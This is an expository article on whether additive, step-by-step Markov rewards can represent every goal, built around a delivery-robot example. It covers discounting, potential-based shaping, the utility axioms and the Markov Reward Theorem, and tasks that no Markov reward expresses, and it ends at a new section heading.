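# Can additive step-by-step rewards represent every goal and every environment?

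## What does it mean for a reward function to represent a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn, largely by trial and error, to act well in surroundings it does not fully control. The agent may be a chess program or a robot, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same framework for animals and people. Everything outside the agent is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a single number, the reward. The history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the agent's task is to find a policy that makes the sum of rewards over time as large as possible on average.

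Most of the theory assumes a simplified environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the state summarises the history, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In chess, for example, the state must include whether the king has moved as well as the position of the pieces, because castling is illegal once the king has moved. A Markov reward is one that depends only on the current step (the state, the action and the next state).

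The sum of rewards that the agent maximises is called the return. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot with a parcel. It can leave the parcel with a neighbour, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the job, or drive to a bridge, which gives −1 for the battery it drains. From the bridge it can cross and hand the parcel to the addressee, for a reward of 10, or put it in a locker on the near side, for 3. Either of these ends the job. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 for crossing, −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 for the locker and 4 for the neighbour, so the robot should cross. With γ = 0.4, the return for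 crossing is only 3, so the robot should leave the parcel with the neighbour. The rewards are the same in both cases but the best choice is different, so the discount factor is part of the goal.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed what became known as the reward hypothesis. It holds that having any goal or purpose can be understood as trying to make the total of "a received scalar signal", added up over time, as large as possible on average. The scalar signal is the reward, a single number. The sentence later appeared in Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the hypothesis to both Sutton and Michael Littman, and the lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) also cite a 2017 talk by Littman alongside Sutton's original web page.

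Reward here does not mean pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas in which the example was an athlete who trains through pain for a later achievement. Sutton's hypothesis is about what a goal is, which makes it narrower than the "reward is enough" thesis of 2021. That thesis is about where intelligence comes from, and holds that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward.

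The sentence packs together four commitments, and an objection to one of them need not touch the others.

- **One number.** Lateness, battery drain and danger to pedestrians must all convert into a single figure.
- **A sum.** The figures add, so a good enough step makes up for any bad one. Someone who judges a day by its worst moment is not adding.
- **A step at a time.** Each figure depends on the current step alone. Crossing the bridge pays 10 whether or not the robot scraped a parked car on the way there, unless the state includes the scrape.
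- **An expectation.** Uncertain returns count at their average, so an even chance of 20 or nothing is worth exactly as much as a certain 10.

An agent can satisfy some of these assumptions without satisfying the rest. Classical decision theory assigns a utility to each whole outcome and maximises the expected utility. When the outcomes are histories, each history still gets a single number and the agent still maximises its average, but that number may or may not be a sum of rewards for each step.

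"Received" also needs interpreting. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) calls goals subjective if the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective if an outside observer, such as the agent's designer, supplies it. The robot's battery cost could be of the first kind, and the addressee's satisfaction is more plausibly of the second.

### Three senses of "represent"

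A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) uses a distinction from linguistics to explain what gives rewards meaning. Rewards are the syntax, a notation whose elements combine by a rule into larger expressions (returns and their averages). The semantics, what the notation means, is a preference ordering over policies. Two reward functions mean the same thing when they order policies in the same way, much as an active sentence and its passive counterpart describe the same event. The rule for combining rewards must be specified along with them, because the delivery robot's rewards express one goal at γ = 0.9 and another at γ = 0.4.

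The ordering of policies is the middle one of three things that a reward function might be asked to match.

The weakest requirement is that the policy that maximizes reward is also the best policy for the goal. This may be enough for an engineer who only wants the parcel to get across the bridge. But it doesn't constrain how the reward function ranks the other policies, and an agent that never quite learns the best policy will end up with one of those.

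The next requirement is that the reward function rank all policies exactly as the goal does, which is what "represent" means without a qualifier. Other requirements fall between this one and the previous one. Abel and Ho describe earlier work in which the goal is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses it when every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the start state than every unacceptable one.

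We can also require the reward function to rank histories, but when outcomes depend on chance, a ranking of histories does not determine a ranking of policies. Suppose the controls fail at the bridge, so that a robot sent there crosses half the time and ends at the locker half the time. Driving to the bridge is then worth (8 + 1.7)/2 = 4.85 on average, which is more than the neighbour's 4. If the neighbour's were worth 5, the three histories would keep the same order (cross, neighbour, locker), but stopping at the neighbour's would be the better policy. Ranking policies therefore requires preferences over probability distributions on histories, which is what Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be. They count one policy as at least as good as another when, from some length of history onward, the goal always ranks the first policy's distribution at least as high as the second's.

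The inference also fails in the other direction. If the bridge is permanently closed, no policy produces a crossing, so the reward for crossing doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

Researchers disagree about which of these should be called a goal. An ordering over policies applies to only one environment, while preferences over histories can be stated before anyone knows what the environment allows. Bowling and colleagues criticise the policy view on this ground, arguing that if the goal is already a ranking of behaviours, an intelligent agent has little left to work out. Abel and Ho do define the meaning of rewards in terms of policies, but they give an example that shows why reward functions would still be useful to an agent, since goals can be combined in a way that finished behaviours can't. A rat has learned one route that collects a large cheese and a small blue one, and another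 that collects the large cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it goes straight down the middle and misses both small cheeses. If it combines the goals before planning, it collects all three cheeses.

### Many reward functions for one goal

If rewards are notation, one would expect several ways of writing the same thing. Multiplying every reward by 2 is an obvious one. Ng, Harada and Russell found a much less obvious one in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and replace the reward R by

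R′(state, action, next state) = R(state, action, next state) + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

This is potential-based shaping. It is harmless because almost all the extra terms cancel when they are added up along a history that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later state, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a last term. The last term is zero if the final state has potential zero, and discounting shrinks it to nothing if the process runs for ever and the potentials stay bounded. Every policy that starts from s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

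In the robot example, let the potentials be 5 at the depot, 10 at the bridge and 0 once the job is over. The reward becomes 4 − 5 = −1 for the neighbour, −1 + 9 − 5 = 3 for driving to the bridge, 10 − 10 = 0 for crossing, and 3 − 10 = −7 for the locker. The table compares the resulting returns with those from two other changes that look no more drastic.

| Behaviour | Original return | After shaping | Neighbour pays 0 instead of 4 | 10 taken off every reward |
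|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | 8 | 3 | 8 | −11 |
| Neighbour | 4 | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Locker | 1.7 | −3.3 | 1.7 | −17.3 |

Shaping lowers every return by 5, the depot's potential. Cutting the neighbour's reward keeps the best policy but reverses the order of the other two, so the new rewards match the old goal only in the weakest sense. Subtracting 10 from every reward makes each extra step lower the return so much that the robot does best to finish at once. In a task that never ends, the same subtraction would only change the baseline.

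The shaped column also shows that individual rewards can be misleading about the goal. Someone who saw only the shaped rewards, with 3 for arriving at the bridge and nothing for delivering the parcel, might well conclude that the robot's goal was to reach the bridge.

Abel and Ho illustrate the trick with a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. On its own, the extra reward backfires because she can collect the most by repeatedly getting slower and then faster again. A matching penalty for getting slower removes this incentive. Together, the reward and penalty form a difference of potentials, with the runner's speed as the potential.

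Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change of reward other than shaping and the positive linear transformations familiar from utility theory may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the MDP. Shaping is safe even without knowing how the environment behaves. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that it preserves the optimal policies for every choice of transition probabilities and starting distribution. Someone who knows the environment can also change the reward on transitions that never occur. If they care only about the best policy, they can even assign new values to the states and choose any rewards that fit those values, provided that the same actions remain optimal.

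Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour often face this problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) classifies data sources by how much each leaves undetermined about the reward. No matter how long researchers watch an agent act, many reward functions generally fit its behaviour.

### Why the best policy need not flip coins

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Suppose the agent will act as well as possible from the next state onward. Each action available in the current state then has a fixed value, equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent that randomises gets a weighted average of these values, which can't exceed the largest of them. At the bridge, crossing with probability p and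 using the locker otherwise gives 3 + 7p, which is greatest when p = 1.

The same reasoning applies at every state simultaneously, because the state already holds everything that bears on the future and a choice made in one place cannot spoil the choice in another. In symbols, the best achievable value V of a state s satisfies

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where P gives the probability of each next state s′. Under the stated conditions this equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that picks a maximising action in each state is best from every starting point. Ties can make a randomising policy equally good, but never better.

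So no Markov reward in such an MDP can make a coin flip the only optimal policy. If someone wants the robot to cross on exactly half its trips, chosen at random, any reward that makes this optimal also makes it optimal to cross every time.

The argument assumes that the agent can see the state. If two junctions look identical to the robot, and it must turn left at one and right at the other, a fixed rule without memory will always fail at one of them, while flipping a coin at each junction will eventually get it through both. The argument also assumes that the environment's response depends on the action taken and not on the probabilities with which the agent chose it.

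### How the environment moves and what it pays

An MDP can represent the behaviour of other agents in the probabilities that govern the next state or in the rule that sets the reward. Suppose a second robot blocks the bridge on 30% of attempts, and a blocked attempt earns no reward and leaves our robot where it was. This changes the next-state probabilities, and it lowers the return from 8 to about 7.6 if our robot drives to the bridge and keeps trying until it gets across. If instead the addressee rates each delivery and the rating is the reward, her behaviour is part of the reward rule. She is easy to model as part of the environment as long as she rates each kind of delivery the same way every time, or with the same probabilities.

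If she remembers late parcels and marks every delivery down after two of them, the same crossing can earn 10 one week and 6 another, so the reward is no longer Markov in the robot's location. The standard fix is state augmentation, which adds a record of the past, or of the other agent's condition, to the state. The robot may not be able to observe her irritation, but it can count recent late parcels. If that count determines her ratings, the reward is Markov again in the enlarged state, and the goal is unchanged.

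The repair has a price. Each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states, so twenty of them multiply it by about a million, and an agent that learns state by state has that much more to learn. At the limit one can put the entire history into the state. Then any utility over histories becomes a sum of stepwise rewards, with no discounting, if each step pays the change in utility that it brings about:

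reward = u(history including this step) − u(history before it).

If each step's reward is the utility added at that step, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially for any goal that has an expected utility, but that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute the reward, since it requires complete memory. The hypothesis has content only if there are limits on what the state may contain. They ask the stricter question of which preferences a reward based on only the most recent step can capture, and answer it with a set of axioms.

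Even a complete record of the past does not cover every case. Suppose the addressee has read the robot's program and decides how to treat the robot before it has moved. Her decision depends on the robot's policy, which no list of its past actions contains.

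## When can preferences be written as a sum of rewards?

As long as the environment responds only to what the agent does, the best argument for additive rewards is a theorem about how an agent ranks uncertain futures. It gives the exact conditions under which a reward for each step reproduces that ranking. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some utility. Economists, and later reinforcement learning researchers, then worked out when such a utility can be written as a sum of rewards, one for each step.

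### From preferences to a utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. When the outcomes are histories, a lottery might give the delivery robot a 90% chance of driving to the bridge and crossing it, and a 10% chance of driving to the bridge and ending up at the locker. Their four axioms constrain the preferences of whoever has the goal, here the robot's owner.

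The preferences must be complete, meaning that given any two lotteries, the owner prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference is a judgement, unlike having no view. Someone who cannot compare justice with mercy, an example Bowling and colleagues take from the philosopher Ruth Chang, has incomplete preferences. The preferences must also be transitive, so an owner who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

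Independence concerns lotteries that share a component. Suppose the owner prefers a crossing to a delivery to the neighbour, and that on some mornings the depot door jams and the parcel goes nowhere. Independence requires the owner to prefer "a jam or else a crossing" to "a jam or else the neighbour" whenever the chance of a jam is the same in both and less than 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by supposing that chance has already determined whether the door jams, but nobody has looked. If the door has jammed, the choice makes no difference, and if it hasn't, crossing is better.

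Independence has had many critics, and Bowling and colleagues offer them a weaker principle that follows from it, called "sequential consistency". It requires the ranking of two ways of continuing a history to stay the same whether that history is only a possibility or has already happened. They compare violating it to preferring $110 in 101 days over $100 in 100 days, but taking the $100 when day 100 arrives. They find violating sequential consistency much harder to defend than violating independence.

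Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner who would not accept even the smallest chance of injuring a pedestrian for a faster delivery violates continuity.

Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u over histories such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. In the proof, the best history gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Any history in between gets a utility of p, where the owner is indifferent between getting that history for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best history with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the robot example with γ = 0.9, the returns are 8 for crossing, 4 for the neighbour and 1.7 for the locker, so p for the neighbour is (4 − 1.7) / (8 − 1.7), or about 0.37. The choice of 0 and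 1 is arbitrary, so u is unique only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

This theory takes the probabilities as given. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) instead takes the rewards as given and derives the probabilities from an agent's choices among bets. Its result is therefore about what a rational agent believes, and doesn't establish whether rewards can express the agent's goals.

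### Any utility is a sum if the reward can depend on everything

The four axioms don't involve time, so the utility function they produce need not have the form of a sum. It can still be written as one by setting the reward at each step to the change in utility that the step causes, with the utility of the empty history set to 0. This is called the telescoping reward because the intermediate utilities cancel in the total.

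If the moments of a day score 5, 3, 4 and 1, the person who judges a day by its worst moment gives the day so far a utility of 5, then 3, then 3, then 1. The telescoping rewards are 5, −2, 0 and −2, which add up to 1, the score of the worst moment. After the first moment, each reward is the change in the minimum, so calculating it requires remembering the worst score so far.

Remembering one number takes little memory, but in general the reward may depend on every detail of the past. If ten steps are possible at each point, there are ten billion histories of length ten, and each may have a utility unrelated to the others. A Markov reward needs only ten numbers, one for each possible step.

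### Assumptions about policies

Bowling and colleagues asked when those few numbers are enough. Their setting is more general than an MDP because the environment's next observation may depend on the entire history. A step t is an observation and the action the agent takes in response.

A reward function r gives each kind of step a number, and a discount function γ gives each kind of step a factor between 0 and 1. The expected return over the first n steps is the average of

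r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + … ,

cut off after n terms. Letting the discount vary with the step, an idea of Martha White's, puts several standard objectives under one formula. A constant 0.9 gives the usual discounted return, a factor of 1 everywhere gives a plain total, and a factor of 0 on delivery ends the episode, because nothing afterwards counts.

Bowling and colleagues compare policies by reward the same way they compare them by goal. One policy is at least as good as another if its expected n-step return is at least as high for every n from some point onward. They read the reward hypothesis as the claim that some r and γ make the two comparisons agree for every pair of policies.

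This rule also covers average reward per step. Suppose one policy spends 100 on a better battery and then earns 1 per step, while another earns 0.9 per step from the start. The policy with the battery catches up after 1,000 steps and then stays ahead, consistent with its higher average. But the rule leaves some pairs of policies unranked. If a policy's undiscounted rewards run 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on, its total alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so it is neither at least as good as a policy that earns nothing nor at least as bad. Preferences over policies can therefore be incomplete even when preferences over lotteries are complete. Abel and Ho call the rule natural but only one choice among several, which matters because Abel also co-wrote the theorem.

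### The temporal indifference axiom

Lotteries can measure how strong a preference is without using utilities. If A is better than B by the same margin as C is better than D, then an even chance of A or D is exactly as good as an even chance of B or C. Lotteries with uneven odds can show that one margin is, for example, 0.9 times another.

Bowling and colleagues use this to say what happens when a step comes before a future. Write t·A for the lottery in which step t comes first and a history drawn from A follows. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for every step t and all lotteries A and B the agent is indifferent between

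- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Putting t in front of any two futures multiplies the margin between them by the same factor, γ(t).

The undiscounted case, γ(t) = 1, is the easiest to picture because both probabilities are one half. Let t be the drive to the bridge, worth −1, let A be crossing, worth 10, and let B be using the locker, worth 3. In the first lottery, the robot drives and then crosses on heads, and starts at the bridge and uses the locker on tails. In the second, it drives and then uses the locker on heads, and crosses without driving on tails. Each lottery contains a crossing, a locker delivery and a drive, each with probability one half. The expected totals, (9 + 3)/2 and (2 + 10)/2, are both 6. An agent that satisfies the axiom must be indifferent to which of two equally likely histories the drive comes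 before, even if the drive delays a far better one.

With γ = 0.9, the agent does care which ending is delayed, and it prefers to delay the worse one. Driving and then crossing is worth 8, and driving and then using the locker is worth 1.7. At even odds, the lottery that delays crossing is worth 5.5, and the one that delays the locker is worth 5.85. The odds in the axiom, about 53 to 47, exactly offset this difference, making both lotteries worth about 5.63.

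The axiom fails when a step reverses the preference between two things that may follow it. For example, someone might want coffee after cake but tea otherwise. The margin of coffee over tea is then negative without cake and positive after it, and multiplying a negative margin by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot make it positive. The axiom also fails when a step shrinks some margins more than others.

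### The Markov Reward Theorem

Preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal indifference if and only if their utility can take the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with u = 0 for the empty history.

Applying the equation again to h, and then to what remains of it, produces the discounted sum of rewards.

The proof is short enough to give almost in full. The four older axioms supply a utility u whose zero is free, so set it to 0 at the empty history. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply temporal indifference with A equal to a history h and B equal to the empty history. The two lotteries must have equal expected utility, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) leaves

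u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is the equation in the theorem.

For the converse, suppose that utilities obey the equation. Then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every lottery A, so any two lotteries A and B satisfy u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). Dividing both sides by 1 + γ(t) shows that the two lotteries in the axiom have the same expected utility, so the agent is indifferent between them.

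The telescoping reward is the change that results from adding a step to the end of a history. The theorem needs no memory because it instead adds a step at the beginning and leaves everything after it intact, apart from the common factor γ(t).

The proof is short because temporal indifference is very nearly the conclusion, rewritten as a comparison of lotteries. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to think that goals satisfy the axiom. It is useful because it converts a vague question about whether rewards can capture a goal into specific choices that one could put to the person who has the goal. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers r and γ from such choices. It uses only single steps and the same step taken twice, since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t) reveals γ(t) once r(t) is known. (A step worth exactly 0 reveals nothing this way, and some other step would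 have to follow it.)

The rewards in the theorem are unique up to a positive multiple because the axioms also apply to preferences among unfinished histories. This doesn't conflict with the freedom that shaping allows, since shaping preserves the ranking of policies from a given start but changes how much a history is worth if it stops partway.

### Stationarity, memory and the discount factor

Economists had asked a similar question about consumption over time. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Tjalling Koopmans studied preferences over endless streams of consumption with no uncertainty. His stationarity condition, in the notation of *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024), is that (z, x₁, x₂, …) is at least as good as (z, y₁, y₂, …) exactly when (x₁, x₂, …) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂, …). If two streams begin the same way, dropping the shared beginning and moving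 everything else earlier doesn't change the preference between them. Koopmans showed that this condition, together with continuity and some sensitivity to what happens in each period, implies impatience for broad classes of streams, so he did not have to assume that people discount the future.

When preferences rank only streams without uncertainty, a shared first step may preserve the order of what follows, but the utility of the whole stream could still be any increasing function of the utility of the rest. Preferences over lotteries are much more restrictive, because two utilities that rank all lotteries alike can differ only by a constant and a positive multiple. So if a first step preserves the ranking of all lotteries over what follows, the utility of the whole stream is a constant plus a positive multiple of the utility of the rest. The constant is the step's reward, and the multiple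 is its discount factor.

Forty years before the Markov Reward Theorem, Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, added lotteries to Koopmans' setting and obtained an equation of the same form. Its discount factor depends on current consumption and is always below 1. He also used the same kind of even-odds lottery to show that postponing the worse of two streams is better than postponing the better one. To get a constant factor, he needed to assume as well that preferences over gambles on the first two periods do not depend on later consumption. *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) instead obtains exponential discounting, in which the factor is constant, by adding stationarity to a representation that already gives each period its own weight.

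Reinforcement learning usually assumes a constant discount factor, but Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that rational preferences need not have one. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but can never climb back, and plans that include jumps have their own utilities. Nothing about these preferences looks irrational. But if one chooses rewards at γ = 0.9 that reproduce the values of the best plans, staying on the middle path forever has a value of −20 and staying on the high path −30. These rewards rank the middle path above the high path, which reverses the agent's preference, and Pitis shows that the order is wrong for every constant discount factor below 1.

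Pitis ranks "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. He does not rank finished histories because they leave out risks that did not materialise. A robot that speeds across an icy bridge without skidding has the same history whether or not it would have braked in a skid. He adds three axioms to the standard four: actions that can never occur do not affect preferences; an agent's preferences among plans for later are the same before and after it takes the current action; and the utility of following a policy for n steps before switching to another approaches the utility of following it for ever as n grows. Under these axioms, a prospect's utility is again a reward plus a factor times the expected utility of what follows, where the factor depends on the state and action and may exceed 1.

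Epstein's approach excludes factors above 1. If a step multiplied utility differences by 1.1, repeatedly putting that step in front of a history would make the differences grow without limit, which contradicts his assumption that utilities are bounded. Pitis replies that the argument relies on sequences that may be impossible. A chess program, for example, does not need to rank games in which it plays the same pawn move forever. This reply seems right for preferences within one known environment. Bowling and colleagues, who keep γ between 0 and 1, want goals to be stated before anyone knows the environment. The reply is less convincing for such goals, because any sequence might turn out to be possible.

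Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached much the same equation from a single extra axiom, memorylessness, which says that an agent comparing futures that start from the same state can ignore how it got there. This axiom is weaker than requiring a sum of rewards. Imagine a trip in two legs, with a good road and a bad road on each. On the first leg, the good road is worth 2 but is so tiring that everything afterwards counts at a tenth of its value, while the bad road is worth 1 and leaves the rest at full value. On the second leg, the good road is worth 10 and the bad road 9. The good road is better on each leg taken alone, and it is better on the second leg whichever road came first, as memorylessness requires. Yet two good roads are worth 2 + 1 = 3 and two bad roads are worth 1 + 9 = 10, whereas a plain sum of rewards would rank the two good roads higher.

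Their additivity axiom excludes this. It requires that replacing one past with another never change a preference, even when that past belongs to only one branch of a lottery and the other branches differ. Utility is then an undiscounted sum of rewards, and the traveller can choose the best road for each leg separately. The environment can still have the effect of discounting. A robot that has a 10% chance of shutting down after each step and adds up its rewards without discounting has the same expected return as a robot that never shuts down and uses γ = 0.9.

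Under an even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, only the first and last states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that the goals of chess and freestyle swimming fit this axiom, while those of gymnastics and diving don't, because judges score the whole performance.

| Work | Condition beyond the four standard axioms | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein | Postponing two streams preserves their ranking, whatever comes first | reward + factor × utility of the rest, factor below 1 |
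| Pitis | Plans rank the same before and after the current action | reward + factor × expected utility of the rest, factor may exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, memorylessness | The past does not affect the ranking of futures | reward + factor × utility of the rest, any positive factor |
| Bowling and colleagues | Each step multiplies all margins by its own γ(t) | reward + γ(t) × utility of the rest, γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
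| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, additivity | Exchanging pasts never changes a preference, even within a lottery | reward + utility of the rest |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | potential of the last state − potential of the first |

Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is equivalent to temporal indifference with γ = 1, and that memorylessness is equivalent to temporal indifference without the upper limit on γ. They allow γ to be zero in the second equivalence, but it holds only when γ is positive. A step with γ = 0 makes the agent indifferent among all the futures that follow, and memorylessness forbids that if the agent had preferences among them before that step. This correspondence is the best support for temporal indifference as a principle, because a rule that the agent should ignore how it reached its current situation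 when choosing what to do next is more plausible than a formula about odds and gives nearly the same condition, provided that the situation is defined to include everything relevant.

### The agent's observations and the designer's

So far the steps have consisted of the agent's own observations and actions, which suits subjective goals. Objective goals belong to a designer, who may see different things from the agent. For these goals, Bowling and colleagues apply the same axioms to preferences over the designer's histories, and the theorem still holds with the designer's observations in place of the agent's steps. The designer could then send the agent two signals, a reward and a discount factor, but Bowling and colleagues have the designer send a single reward that is already discounted. With γ = 0.9, the same crossing would earn a reward of 10 as the first step, 9 as the second and 8.1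 as the third.

The designer may also observe or record more than is needed to predict what happens next. Suppose the owner values a crossing at 10, but at only 2 if the robot scraped a car on the way. If steps are described only by location and action, these preferences violate temporal indifference, because a scrape changes the value of the crossing but not of the locker. If the owner records every scrape and each observation includes that record, "crossing with a clean record" and "crossing after a scrape" become different steps, each with a fixed reward.

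This augments the state only on the designer's side, so the difficulty shifts to the robot. If the robot cannot see the record, it receives 10 for one crossing and 2 for another that looks identical, and a policy based only on what it currently sees cannot respond to the difference. The designer's version of the hypothesis is therefore easier to satisfy, and a designer who records everything can always use the telescoping reward.

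### Is every policy a reward maximiser?

The hypothesis can also look empty for a simpler reason. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal if the reward is 1 for every action that agrees with it and −1 for every action that doesn't. This is true even of a policy that drives a robot into a river. If every such policy maximises some reward, knowing that an agent is a reward maximiser doesn't help us predict what it will do.

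The trick cannot make a policy of flipping a coin the only optimal one, and it cannot reward a policy that relies on memory unless the state contains that memory. Its main limitation, though, is that it matches the goal only in the weakest sense, by having the same best policy.

The delivery robot's best policy is to drive to the bridge and cross. Under the imitation reward with γ = 0.9, crossing earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, using the locker earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and stopping at the neighbour's earns −1. This ranks the locker above the neighbour, whereas the original rewards rank the neighbour well above the locker. The order changes because the imitation reward depends on how often the robot agrees with the best policy, not on where the parcel ends up. If the bridge then closes to traffic but the robot can still reach the locker, a robot maximising the imitation reward will go to the locker, while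 one maximising the original rewards will go to the neighbour. Writing the imitation reward also requires knowing the best policy already, so the robot would have no need to look for it.

Pitis found a less artificial version of the same problem. For any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have a best policy, and for any constant γ below 1, exactly one reward function keeps the best policy optimal and gives the correct value to taking any one action and then following the best policy. So even the cliff walker's preferences can be represented in the weakest sense, but these are the rewards that reverse the order of the high and middle paths. Pitis considers this potentially serious because an agent may never find the best policy, and humans, the only general-purpose agents he could point to, are known for falling short of it.

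Representing a full ranking of policies is a much stronger requirement than making one policy the best. With three states and two actions in each, there are 8 deterministic policies and 40,320 ways to rank them without ties. An imitation reward can make any of the 8 the best, but some rankings can't be matched by any Markov reward, even with only two states.

The theorem's axioms therefore limit which goals can be written as a sum of rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Some constrained goals violate independence or continuity, and some attitudes to risk violate temporal indifference. Evidence that people's choices violate the axioms is less decisive because, as Bowling and colleagues note, a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly.

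## What if the worth of a step depends on what came before?

Suppose the delivery robot now makes one delivery every morning and one every afternoon, and can cross the river by the bridge or through a tunnel. Its owner wants it to use each route once a day so that she finds out whether both are open. An afternoon trip through the tunnel is useful only if the robot took the bridge that morning. If the state records only the time of day, no Markov reward expresses her goal.

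The example adapts one from Abel and colleagues, who asked in 2021 which tasks a Markov reward can convey and how one could tell.

### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task can take one of three forms. The first is a set of acceptable policies, such as the two that use each route once. The second is an ordering of policies, which may be partial. Alice might rank a few excellent policies above some good ones, put the terrible ones at the bottom and leave the rest unranked. The third is an ordering of trajectories, which are fixed-length histories of states and actions. This form can express a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

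A reward function expresses an ordering if the returns from the start state are in the same order. For a set of acceptable policies, the strict version requires them all to tie for the highest return, while the loose version only requires each to have a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

For each of the three forms of task, there is an environment and a task of that form that no Markov reward expresses, even when the environment has finitely many states and actions and the policies are deterministic. The two-route example proves all three cases.

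### Why no Markov reward favours using both routes

Call the bridge 1 and the tunnel 2, and let V₁₂ be the return from taking the bridge every morning and the tunnel every afternoon. With a discount factor of 0.9 per delivery, the mornings have a total weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, and the afternoons have a total weight of about 4.74. Afternoon follows morning whichever route the robot takes, so these weights are the same for every policy. If the bridge pays m₁ in the morning and a₁ in the afternoon, and the tunnel pays m₂ and a₂, then

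V₁₂ = 5.26m₁ + 4.74a₂ and V₂₁ = 5.26m₂ + 4.74a₁,

V₁₁ = 5.26m₁ + 4.74a₁ and V₂₂ = 5.26m₂ + 4.74a₂.

Both lines add up to the same total, so V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both have higher values than the two unacceptable ones. A different discount factor would change the weights but not the equation.

The equation assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the next state, but the conclusion holds even if they do. If a policy is not optimal from every state, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every state. Changing one action in "bridge, then tunnel" gives either "bridge twice" or "tunnel twice", and the same is true of "tunnel, then bridge". So if both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, both must be optimal from every state. But then both actions are optimal in both states, and all four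 policies tie.

The loose version is easier to satisfy. If the owner objects only to using the tunnel twice, the other three policies can't tie for best, because the equation would then force the fourth to tie with them. But with a reward of 1 for the bridge and 0 for the tunnel, their returns are 10, 5.26 and 4.74, all above the return of 0 for using the tunnel twice. This environment has 15 non-empty sets of acceptable policies. Markov rewards can express 9 of them in the strict sense and 13 in the loose sense. They can't express "use each route once" or "use the same route twice" in either sense.

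Abel and colleagues give a more familiar task of the same kind, in which an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must then keep moving in it. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

### A preference about a place the robot never visits

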